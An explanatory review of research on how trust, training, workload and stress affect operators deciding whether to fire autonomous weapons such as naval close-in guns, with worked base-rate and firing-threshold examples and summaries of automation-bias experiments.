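# How trust, training, workload and stress affect the decision to use an autonomous weapon

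## The decision, the people who make it, and what has been studied

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Two naval examples, the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, are rapid-fire guns from the 1970s that defend ships at close range. They search for incoming threats, track them and shoot at anything that matches a set profile, such as a certain speed and angle of approach. The crew sets the limits of the profile and switches the gun on. Neither gun needs artificial intelligence, and both will also shoot at a friendly target that fits the profile, as Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*, a book chapter on human factors in military AI. The Harpy operates further from human observation. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches an area until it detects a radar matching its criteria, then dives into the radar.

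In both cases people choose a class of targets and the machine picks the individual one. The person who switches the weapon on may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, and has to judge how it will behave in a situation that has not happened yet. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a growing distance in time, space and understanding between the human decision to use force and its consequences.

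Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Some scholars use a stricter definition that requires the weapon to be able to learn or govern itself. Schraagen objects that no existing weapon would meet this definition, and that commanders would probably refuse one that did because they could not predict its behavior. The directive's broader definition is also more practical for studying operators because it includes weapons that crews have used.

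A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but leaves the attack to people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can be used in any of them. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

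The same hardware can be either kind of system. The Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Because a crew can switch from one kind to the other by changing a setting, research on how people treat a machine's advice is relevant to both.

### Five decisions and the time for each

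"Using" an autonomous weapon covers at least five decisions. Different people make them, with anywhere from months to almost no time to decide. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weapon out, with limits on area, targets and duration | Commander, with planners and legal advisers | Hours to months |
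| Activating it | Operator, under orders or standing authority | Minutes or more for a planned launch; seconds in self-defence |
| Choosing automatic or semi-automatic mode | Commander by standing order, or operator on the spot | Usually before the attack; seconds once it has begun |
| Authorising a shot | Operator, in semi-automatic mode | Seconds, in air defence or at a gate |
| Stopping a shot | Operator, in automatic mode | Seconds or less; none if the weapon allows no intervention |

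The first decision involves the most people. Schraagen notes that targeting can occupy hundreds of people for months. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* explains that commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and can limit it to a geographic area, certain categories of target or a set period. They make these decisions without fully knowing how the system will perform or how the surroundings will change. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides control into three kinds: control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment in which it operates, and through interaction with it during use. Once the weapon is running, the operator depends mostly on interaction.

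People may have very little time to make this decision. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that comes into view 15 kilometres from a ship arrives in 50 seconds, and the crew has to spend part of that time identifying it.

In semi-automatic mode the operator is *in the loop*, and the weapon fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode the operator is *on the loop*, and the weapon fires unless a person stops it. Once a Harpy is in flight, people are *out of the loop*. The choice of mode matters most when the operator does nothing. If an overloaded operator fails to react, a threat gets through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the weapon fires whether or not it should. Whoever chose the mode, perhaps hours earlier and with no particular target in mind, also determined which of these mistakes a lapse of attention can cause.

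Just Security argues that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone in the chain, and that the limits commanders set can do more than a last-minute intervention. That seems right for a munition on a planned strike but less convincing for self-defence, where the person at the console may have to activate the weapon, pick the mode and decide whether to hold fire, all within a minute.

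### What the terms mean

*A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented case in which attackers have spent months driving cars full of explosives at the gate of a military base in a city. The cars look like ordinary traffic until they accelerate. The base commander has authorised remotely activated guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a guard gives the order, the guns can fire automatically inside a defined zone. People who work on the base cannot always keep out of the zone, and the guard may misidentify a car. This case, slightly extended, helps to define each term by example.

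*Trust* is the guard's belief that the gun will do its task correctly in the situation at hand, which here means stopping the bomber and not firing on the delivery van. *Reliance* is what the guard does, such as leaving the gun in automatic mode. A guard who doubts the gun may still leave it on because the commander ordered it or because people react more slowly than the gun does. We therefore cannot tell from a trust questionnaire which guards would have switched the gun off.

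*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is under current conditions. Suppose the gun works well in clear daylight and badly in blowing dust. A guard with calibrated trust lets it run on a clear day and takes over when dust starts to blow. To do this, the guard has to know that the gun works badly in dust.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the guard authorises fire on a car that the screen marks as hostile without looking at who is inside, or waves a lorry through because no alarm sounded. *Disuse* means refusing or neglecting to use a system that would have done the task better. For example, the guard turns the gun off after two false alarms, and the next bomber gets through while the guard is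 still aiming by hand.

*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on the operator's attention and time, compared with how much of each is available. Watching a screen, for example, is much harder when the operator must also answer the radio and check passes. *Stress* is the mental and bodily response to threat, time pressure or fatigue, as in a guard finishing a night shift a week after a bomb killed a colleague. Workload and stress often rise together, but a long, quiet watch may involve almost no work and still leave a person exhausted.

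*Situation awareness* means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it is likely to do next. The guard sees a mechanic in the firing zone, understands that the gun could hit him, and expects him to be behind the barrier in a few seconds. Each of those steps can fail separately.

*Nominal human control* is an arrangement in which a person formally decides but lacks the time, knowledge or means to decide differently from the machine. A guard who sees a red square on a screen and has two seconds to press a button marked "approve" does authorise the shot, but that authorisation means little. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person can become a "passive approver" of what a decision-support system recommends. Just Security makes the same criticism of autonomous weapons whose displays hide uncertainty or limit the means to override them, saying that intervention becomes "more symbolic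 than substantive".

### Meaningful human control

States in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have regularly used the phrase "meaningful human control" for what nominal control lacks. Many support it as a principle, but they do not agree on what it means. Heijnen and colleagues found no consensus on how to put it into practice. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement, and proposes testing a weapon by time, geography and discernment.

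Schraagen breaks the dispute into questions about what people control, who exercises control and what it is for. Control could mean approving each shot, being able to intervene when a weapon fails, or directing the whole process that leads to an attack. At one end of the debate, ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* holds that the machine should depend on human input in real time, since otherwise nobody can establish what the operator intended. At the other, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that a weapon with nobody in or on the loop can still be under meaningful control if it extends the will of the people who deploy it.

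Part of this disagreement is about law and morals, which no experiment will settle. Another part is about what people can do. Schraagen doubts that putting a person in or on the loop amounts to meaningful control when the pace is fast and the operator is overloaded, tired or under stress. How much protection a rule requiring operators' approval adds depends on whether operators in those conditions catch a fair share of the machine's errors or mostly endorse whatever it proposes. States are still some way from writing such a rule. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended the talks to 2028 without a commitment to binding law, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

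### The missing field studies

Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) found no publication that directly examined how field operators decide whether to deploy a lethal autonomous weapon. Their paper, *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is a scoping review, a survey that maps what research exists on a question. They searched Scopus, ProQuest and Web of Science and screened 642 publications for work on the factors that affect an operator's decision. Most dealt with the governance, design and development of the weapons.

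The review used a socio-technical framework known as SOTEF to sort what was missing. Heijnen and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their "Socio-Technical Feedback" loop, which is made up of four loops running at different speeds. Governance is the slowest and sets the laws and policies. Design specifies what the people and the machine will each do, development builds the system and the organisation around it, and operation is its use in the field. Each slower loop constrains the faster ones, and experience from the faster ones should flow back. In this model, the guard's choice at the gate depends on decisions other people made years before, and those people need to learn what the guard did. The publications that Shekh and colleagues screened cover the first three loops at length but contain very little about the person in the fourth.

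The review identifies five gaps in the research: organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands. Studies of organisational culture could examine, for instance, whether a unit blames its members more for letting an attacker through than for a wrongful shot. Studies of training could test whether operators who have practised with a failing system switch it off sooner. System characteristics include what the display shows about the machine's uncertainty, human factors include fatigue and attention, and operational demands include the pace of an attack. These factors probably interact. A training effect measured in rested operators, for example, may not last through a night under fire, which makes the lack of field data a more serious problem.

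This finding is limited because academic databases do not hold classified trials, so armies may know more than they have published. The review also asked only about field operators deciding to deploy lethal autonomous weapons, and a study of volunteers in a simulator can be relevant even if it does not answer that question. Still, other publications report similar gaps. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a literature review, found gaps in the understanding of how trust works when autonomous weapons are developed and deployed, and *Conscientious Centaurs* reports that there is little research on the moral and psychological effects on the people who will use them.

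No published field study appears to have filled the gap since September 2025. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph on a similar subject, proposes principles for using these weapons, including accountability for the operators who authorise missions. It tests these principles on historical and hypothetical scenarios, but contains no data on how operators choose.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind supplies only part of what is missing. Theory suggests whether a factor such as workload should make the operator more or less likely to use the weapon, and why. It is much less useful for predicting the size of the effect, or what happens when high workload favours leaving the weapon on and a recent false alarm favours turning it off. Laboratory experiments can measure the size of an effect and identify its cause, because the researcher changes one factor and holds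 the rest steady. But the weapon is simulated and no lives are at risk. Schraagen repeats an engineers' warning about the gap between a demonstration and the real thing, which applies to demonstrations of human behaviour as much as to machines.

Surveys of soldiers sample the right population, but they record what soldiers say they would trust, often before they have used anything like an autonomous weapon. In field trials, soldiers use real equipment, so researchers can observe whether they rely on it as well as ask what they think of it, but the soldiers don't face an enemy.

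Accident investigations provide the most direct evidence about the decision itself. They can reconstruct, sometimes second by second, what a crew saw and did under a threat it believed to be real. But the sample is badly skewed, because cases in which a crew trusted the machine and was right are not investigated. Investigators also know the outcome, which can bias how they judge the crew's decisions. Laboratory studies have nearly the opposite weaknesses, so findings supported by both are considerably more credible. Reports from current wars cover newer systems on a far larger scale, but they often concern decision-support software. They also depend on what soldiers, officials and manufacturers choose to disclose, which is seldom enough to establish how long someone looked at a particular target before approving it.

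## Theories of how trust, training, workload and stress change reliance on a machine

Most theories about how people use automatic machines come from research on cockpits, factories and power stations. Researchers wanted to know why pilots let a faulty autopilot fly them into the ground, or why mill workers reject a controller that does the job better than they do. An operator deciding whether to fire an autonomous weapon must also judge how far to rely on a machine, and an invented case helps show what each theory predicts.

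Suppose a ship's air-defence system follows every aircraft in the area and shows each one on the screen as a *track*. The system labels some tracks "hostile", and in semi-automatic mode the operator decides whether to shoot at them. It gives that label to 95% of the hostile tracks (its detection rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Two per cent of all tracks are hostile. The numbers in this example do not describe any real system.

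### What a "hostile" label is worth

Out of 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile, and the system labels 19 of them as hostile. It also labels 49 of the 980 harmless tracks as hostile, so only 19 of the 68 labels the operator sees, about 28%, are right. The system classifies 95% of tracks correctly, but most of its "hostile" labels are wrong because harmless tracks are so much more common. The share of tracks that are hostile is called the *base rate*.

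In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's basic terms. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is relying on it too little. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who will work with the result, leaving the operator with whatever duties remain. In their account, disuse is commonly a response to false alarms, which often occur because the designer ignored the base rate of the event being detected when trading off false alarms against missed detections.

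In the example, an operator who has seen 49 of 68 labels turn out wrong may well stop taking any of them seriously, including the 19 correct ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect and notes that it is hard to avoid when the base rate is low and the designer also wants few misses. For labels to be right 80% of the time at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. If the designer only raised the threshold for applying a label, the system would miss more attackers.

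The same system could also lead to misuse if the operator has not yet seen it fail. Parasuraman and Riley's scheme is better for classifying such errors than for predicting them. They accept that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is difficult to predict who will use a machine.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* traces errors in the use of automation to three causes. Operators may not recognise that they can choose between the machine and doing the task by hand, they may misjudge how well each option would work, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. An operator who forgets that the weapon has a manual mode, one who thinks false alarms hardly ever happen, and one who fires on a doubtful label for fear of a reprimand could all shoot at the same airliner. Better information about the system's error rate would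 help only the operator who misjudged it.

### Trust, training and expectation

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can interrupt this sequence. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but run out of time to switch it on.

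On this account, trust matters most when the machine is too complex to understand fully and procedures do not cover the situation, and less in stable settings with firm rules. We should therefore expect an operator's trust to affect the decision to fire more in a confused engagement than in a drill with a checklist.

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other aspects of how well trust matches the machine. *Resolution* is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If resolution is poor, the operator's trust would barely change even if false alarms rose from 1% to 5%. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The ship's radar may locate an aircraft very accurately but be poor at showing whose it is. An operator whose trust lacks specificity will carry confidence in the radar's report of position over to its report of ownership.

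Calibration has the most direct effect in the example. An operator who believes that the system mislabels only 0.1% of harmless tracks, instead of 5%, expects a label to be right about 95% of the time.

| What the operator believes | Hostile tracks labelled, per 1,000 tracks | Harmless tracks labelled, per 1,000 tracks | Chance that a label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of tracks are hostile; false alarms 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
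| 2% of tracks are hostile; false alarms 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 30% of tracks are hostile; false alarms 5% | 285 | 35 | 89% |

Training could easily produce the belief in the second row. If an exercise includes few harmless aircraft, the system has few chances to raise a false alarm, and the crew comes away believing that it doesn't raise them. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: what the machine has done (*performance*), how it works (*process*) and what its designers built it for (*purpose*). The exercise supplies only information about performance. An operator who also knows that the label depends on speed and angle of approach can work out that the system might apply it to a descending airliner, without having seen this happen. Trust that rests on only one kind of information also tends to be fragile, so the same crew might shift to disuse after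 its first bad week at sea.

The third row involves no mistake about the machine. If 30% of tracks are hostile, perhaps because an attack has begun, a system with the same error rates is right 89% of the time when it labels a track hostile. Calibrated trust in the label therefore depends partly on the traffic as well as the machine. A crew whose commanders have told it to expect an attack will treat the label as 89% reliable, but if the traffic is in fact ordinary, the label is right only 28% of the time. Teaching the crew the system's error rates would not correct this, because the crew would also need to know the base rate of hostile tracks, which may be unknown in a new conflict.

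Operators also compare the machine with themselves. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* cites a small body of research on automation that people can turn on and off. This research suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence affects whether people use the automation, while the machine's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. If that holds for weapons, operators who doubt their ability to identify aircraft will be more inclined to choose automatic mode, even if the machine is no better at it. The claim about accuracy seems too strong to be true in general, since people usually notice when a machine fails all the time.

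### The threshold for firing

A 28% chance of being right sounds like far too little to fire on, but this depends on what each mistake costs. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of missing an attacker. If the probability that the track is hostile is *p*, then firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Firing is the less costly choice when

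*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrong shot is four times as bad as a missed attacker, the threshold is 0.80. A label that is 28% likely to be right falls well short of that, so an operator who knows the true figure holds fire or looks for more evidence. An operator who believes the label is 95% likely to be right fires. If a missed attacker is three times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the 28% label is enough to justify a shot, although most such shots will hit something harmless. The formula doesn't supply *W* and *M*, and whoever sets them is making a legal and moral judgment.

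The formula also applies to the choice of mode. An operator who selects automatic mode is in effect approving every label in advance, which makes sense only if the average label meets the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, this operator should leave the system in semi-automatic mode on an ordinary day and could justify switching to automatic once 30% of tracks are hostile.

Operators in semi-automatic mode can add their own evidence, such as an altitude reading or a radio call. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on ambiguous evidence, to model the person and the machine as two detectors, each with an imperfect view of the same object. Under this theory, the label should change how much further evidence the operator asks for. The label in the example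 leaves odds of 19 to 49 that the track is hostile, and a threshold of 0.80 requires odds of 4 to 1. The operator's own evidence must therefore be about ten times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. A glance at the screen will rarely provide evidence that strong. With the threshold at 0.25, the label is enough on its own, and the operator needs further evidence only to call the shot off.

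### Threat and stress

Stress can change either *M* or *W*, and so lower or raise the threshold. An operator who expects to die if the attacker gets through will put a high value on *M*, which lowers the threshold. This can be justified, because a missile that would sink the ship does make *M* large. It is a mistake if fear has raised *M* beyond what the facts support, but an observer who sees only the shot cannot tell which case it was. In a unit that has just shot down a friendly aircraft, operators may instead put a higher value on *W* than on *M*, and the theory then predicts that they will hold fire on labels they would have accepted a week earlier.

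Stress can also limit what the operator notices. The standard account, which goes back to J. A. Easterbrook's *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), is that people use a narrower range of information as arousal rises, losing what is peripheral to the task first. This helps at first because it removes distractions, but as arousal rises further, people start to lose information they need. A frightened operator may keep watching the red label at the centre of the screen, miss the altitude figure in the corner, and so fail to revise the probability they formed from the label.

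This account predicts that operators under stress will cross-check less, but not, by itself, that they will obey the machine more. If an operator is focused on a shape in the binoculars, narrowed attention could just as well lead them to ignore the machine's label. The design of the display, especially what is at its centre, should therefore affect whether stress makes operators wrongly follow the machine or wrongly ignore it.

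In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has long campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, applies the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning to the approval of targets. Fast reasoning takes little effort, but people using it play down ambiguity, favour what they already believe and consider only the evidence in front of them. Slow reasoning can correct these faults but needs attention and memory, which stress and competing tasks use up. Sharkey therefore ranks forms of human control by how much deliberation they allow. They allow the most when a person considers a target before starting any attack, less when the person only approves a target that the machine has selected, and hardly any when the person has a few seconds to veto it.

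His account predicts that operators will mostly give a fast answer to a prompt to approve. In the example, an operator who hears that the system detects 95% of attackers will find it easiest to conclude that a label is 95% likely to be right. The operator with the wrong false-alarm rate reached the same figure by misjudging the machine, whereas this operator confuses two probabilities.

Fast reasoning can be at least as good as slow reasoning when people have seen thousands of cases and learned each time whether they were right, because they can then recognise a pattern quickly and well. Air-defence crews may go their whole careers without seeing a real attack, so they probably do not get enough of this practice, except perhaps in a long war.

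### Too many labels and too few

The difficulty of getting practice is central to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about factories and power plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the person with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge argues that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

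Physical skills and knowledge both fade without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

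Operators also have trouble taking over quickly. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once lacks that picture and can decide only on minimal information. This suggests that an operator on the ship who has spent three hours supervising automatic mode and suddenly has to judge one track will know little about it beyond its label. Bainbridge's account therefore predicts that even an operator who does not particularly trust the machine will rely on it.

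The navy installed the system because it does the job better or faster than a person, but then asks a person to check the label and make sure the system is working properly. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If a computer decides faster than people can, and from more variables, the person monitoring it cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. To make proper checking possible, the computer would have to work at a pace and by criteria that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. The weapon would then lose some of the speed the navy bought it for.

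A heavy workload can leave labels unchecked even when the operator is able to check them properly. Suppose 40 labels appear each hour and a proper check takes three minutes. One operator can check only 20 of them an hour, however careful they are. If the operator approves the other 20 without checking, about 14 harmless aircraft come under fire, and if the operator refuses them all, five or six attackers get through.

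Heavy workload does not by itself make one of these outcomes more likely, because the weapon's mode determines what happens to a label that nobody has looked at. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, leaving labels unexamined may be abuse as much as misuse, since the operator did not decide how many people would share the work.

An attack makes the shortage much worse. If the number of tracks stays the same and the hostile share rises from 2% to 30%, the number of labels rises from 40 to about 188 an hour, and the operator can check roughly one in nine. Each label is also more likely to be right, so skipping a check does less harm on average. The crew could therefore learn from the attack that approving labels unchecked works fairly well, and this habit would become dangerous when traffic returned to normal.

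Divided attention, as well as lack of time, can leave labels unchecked. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), when several tasks compete, people tend to shift their attention from the one a machine is handling to those they must do by hand. An operator who is also answering the radio may therefore check fewer than the 20 labels that time allows. Checking the machine less often than one should is called *complacency*. The paper treats complacency and automation bias as closely related results of too much trust, and predicts more bias when the machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. This implies that operators will probably comply more with a display that reads "engage" than with one that shows speed, height and identity. Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because people also follow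 faulty aids when they have nothing else to do.

Bainbridge, drawing on wartime and later studies of lookouts, holds that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, on the crews of armoured vehicles, adds that people are particularly poor at this after disrupted sleep. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when it fails. In the example, the system misses one hostile track in every 1,000 and leaves it unlabelled among 931 harmless ones, where hardly any operator would look for it.

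Bainbridge recommends more practice, either by letting people control the system by hand for part of each shift or by using simulators. She warns that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies more than fixed responses. She also notes that it is no use training people to follow instructions and then relying on them for intelligence. The systems that most rarely need a person may require the greatest investment in training. She expected disuse as well as overreliance. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

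### How much the person contributes

An operator who approves nearly everything may add little to the outcome. Douer and Meyer measure the person's *causal* responsibility, which is their actual share in producing the outcome, as distinct from legal liability or the duties in a job description.

The measure comes from information theory and rests on *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain something is. Call the operator's action *X* (fire or hold) and the machine's output *Y* (label or no label). *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do before we know anything. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine displayed. Responsibility is the ratio:

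Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

If the operator fires on every label and never otherwise, the machine's output leaves no uncertainty about what the operator will do, so the score is 0, even though a person pressed the button each time. If the operator's actions have no connection with the machine's output, the score is 1.

Suppose the ship faces the original 2% base rate and its operator never fires on unlabelled tracks. Under the formula, an operator who has time to check every label and always identifies the aircraft correctly scores about 0.43. This is well below 1 because the machine still determines which tracks the operator considers. An operator who checks half the labels and approves the rest scores about 0.25, and one who checks only a tenth scores about 0.07.

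Douer and Meyer's theoretical version of the measure assumes a rational person who knows the machine's properties and makes the best use of it. Such a person should have little to contribute when the machine is far better than they are. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure a meaningful contribution, and their two laboratory experiments broadly supported the model's predictions. The measure is thus one precise way to define nominal human control, which can arise even when no one is lazy or careless.

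However, a high score is not evidence of good control. An operator who tosses a coin for each label and fires on heads would score about 0.32, because the toss can't be predicted from the label. That is higher than the score of the conscientious but overloaded operator who checks half. The formula counts any departure from the machine's output as the person's contribution, whether it comes from judgment or chance. A rule that required a minimum score would therefore need a separate test of whether the operator's departures improve the results. A score near zero is easier to interpret, since it means the approval step changed almost nothing.

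### Whether following the machine is a bias

These calculations also cast doubt on the term "automation bias". If the machine is better than the person, following it is often the best policy, even when some evidence points the other way. In the attack where 30% of tracks are hostile, the odds that a track labelled hostile really is hostile are about 8 to 1, and the stricter threshold for firing is 4 to 1. Contrary evidence should therefore stop the shot only if it is more than twice as likely to come from a harmless aircraft as from a hostile one. An operator who notices a slightly odd altitude and fires anyway has weighed the evidence correctly. Calling this a bias because the aircraft turned out to be friendly would be judging the decision by its result.

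In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the *strong* form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form fits the explanation that people rely on the machine to save mental effort. The strong form fits the explanation that they overtrust the machine, giving it more authority than it deserves.

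On their account, the weak form resembles negligence. The strong form troubles them because the operator defers to the machine as an authority, and so gives up both independent agency and a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

The reply is partly right about weapons. States and armies often put a person in the loop precisely to get a second opinion, and an operator who defers on principle does not provide one. But the reply does not fully answer the objection, because the operator with the odd altitude reading did exercise judgment and reached the same answer as the machine. It seems better to reserve "bias" for operators who give the machine more weight than its reliability supports, such as the operator who believes its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. At the stricter threshold, that operator would hold fire only if the evidence were nearly five times as likely to come from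 a harmless aircraft as from a hostile one. At the lower threshold, it would have to be about 58 times as likely. This operator may look at everything on the screen and reason correctly, so that the only mistake is the belief about the machine.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that an operator's error may not count as automation bias if an unreasonable workload left no real chance to check, even if contrary evidence was available. Whoever planned the watch would then be at fault for the 20 labels that nobody had time to check. An experimenter or investigator who wants to show that an operator was biased therefore has to establish that the contrary evidence was strong enough to outweigh the label and that the operator had time to find it.

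## Experiments on trust, experience and following a machine's advice

Experimenters can control how strong the contrary evidence is and how long a participant has to find it, but most participants have been students or online volunteers.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which the researchers hid some of these features and gave them 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

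Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. But they decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the description was unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for the human analyst when they thought the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when they thought the adviser was still being tested. They seem to have been more forgiving of an unfinished AI than of a partly trained analyst.

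Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. They measured familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications), and combined the three into an index. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how likely a person was to switch after advice from the AI.

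| Measure of background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four rows rise and then fall, as predicted, but the differences are modest. The 16% for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

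Half of the advice was right, so switching is not always over-reliance, and a group that switches less may be rejecting good advice as well as bad. Horowitz and Kahn therefore looked at whether switches corrected mistakes or introduced them. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, though it covers only some of the participants.

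People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures skill, and a skilled person has good reason to switch less.

The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has no evidence to weigh against the advice, and on average does no worse by following it. Much of the switching in this experiment may therefore have been harmless, so it would be a mistake to treat the 23% as a rate of automation bias.

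Participants whose general trust in AI was below the median paid little attention to the information about testing, while those above the median switched substantially more often for an AI described as well tested. Publishing good test results may therefore have little effect on the military operators who most doubt the machine. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by its guidance.

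### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) added a decision to fire in two experiments, one with 135 people from a university and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

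A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

| Result | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
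| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct, when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds where the robot disagreed, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than random guessing. This was possible because their first answers were usually right, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was usually wrong when it disagreed.

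These rates are far higher than the 23% in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, partly because that figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and people had no reason to switch. Their adviser was right at random, so it would have disagreed about half the time. If nearly all the switches came after a disagreement, people gave way in about 46% of disagreements. That is still less often than in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because participants in those experiments were working from memory and could not look at the marked image again.

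Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what participants had reason to believe. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves changed their answers more often. Changing an answer was sensible for someone who believed the robot was better, but nothing participants had seen the robot do supported that belief. In Lee and See's terms, they knew the robot's purpose but had no information about its performance.

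Participants used their own judgment to some extent. In the university sample, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66% confident in it, compared with about 49% for those who changed theirs. Participants were also more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones.

The robot also had less influence when its advice favoured killing. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies. This is consistent with people setting a higher threshold for firing because they consider shooting a civilian worse than failing to shoot an enemy, even in a simulation. The overall rate of reversals doesn't show this difference.

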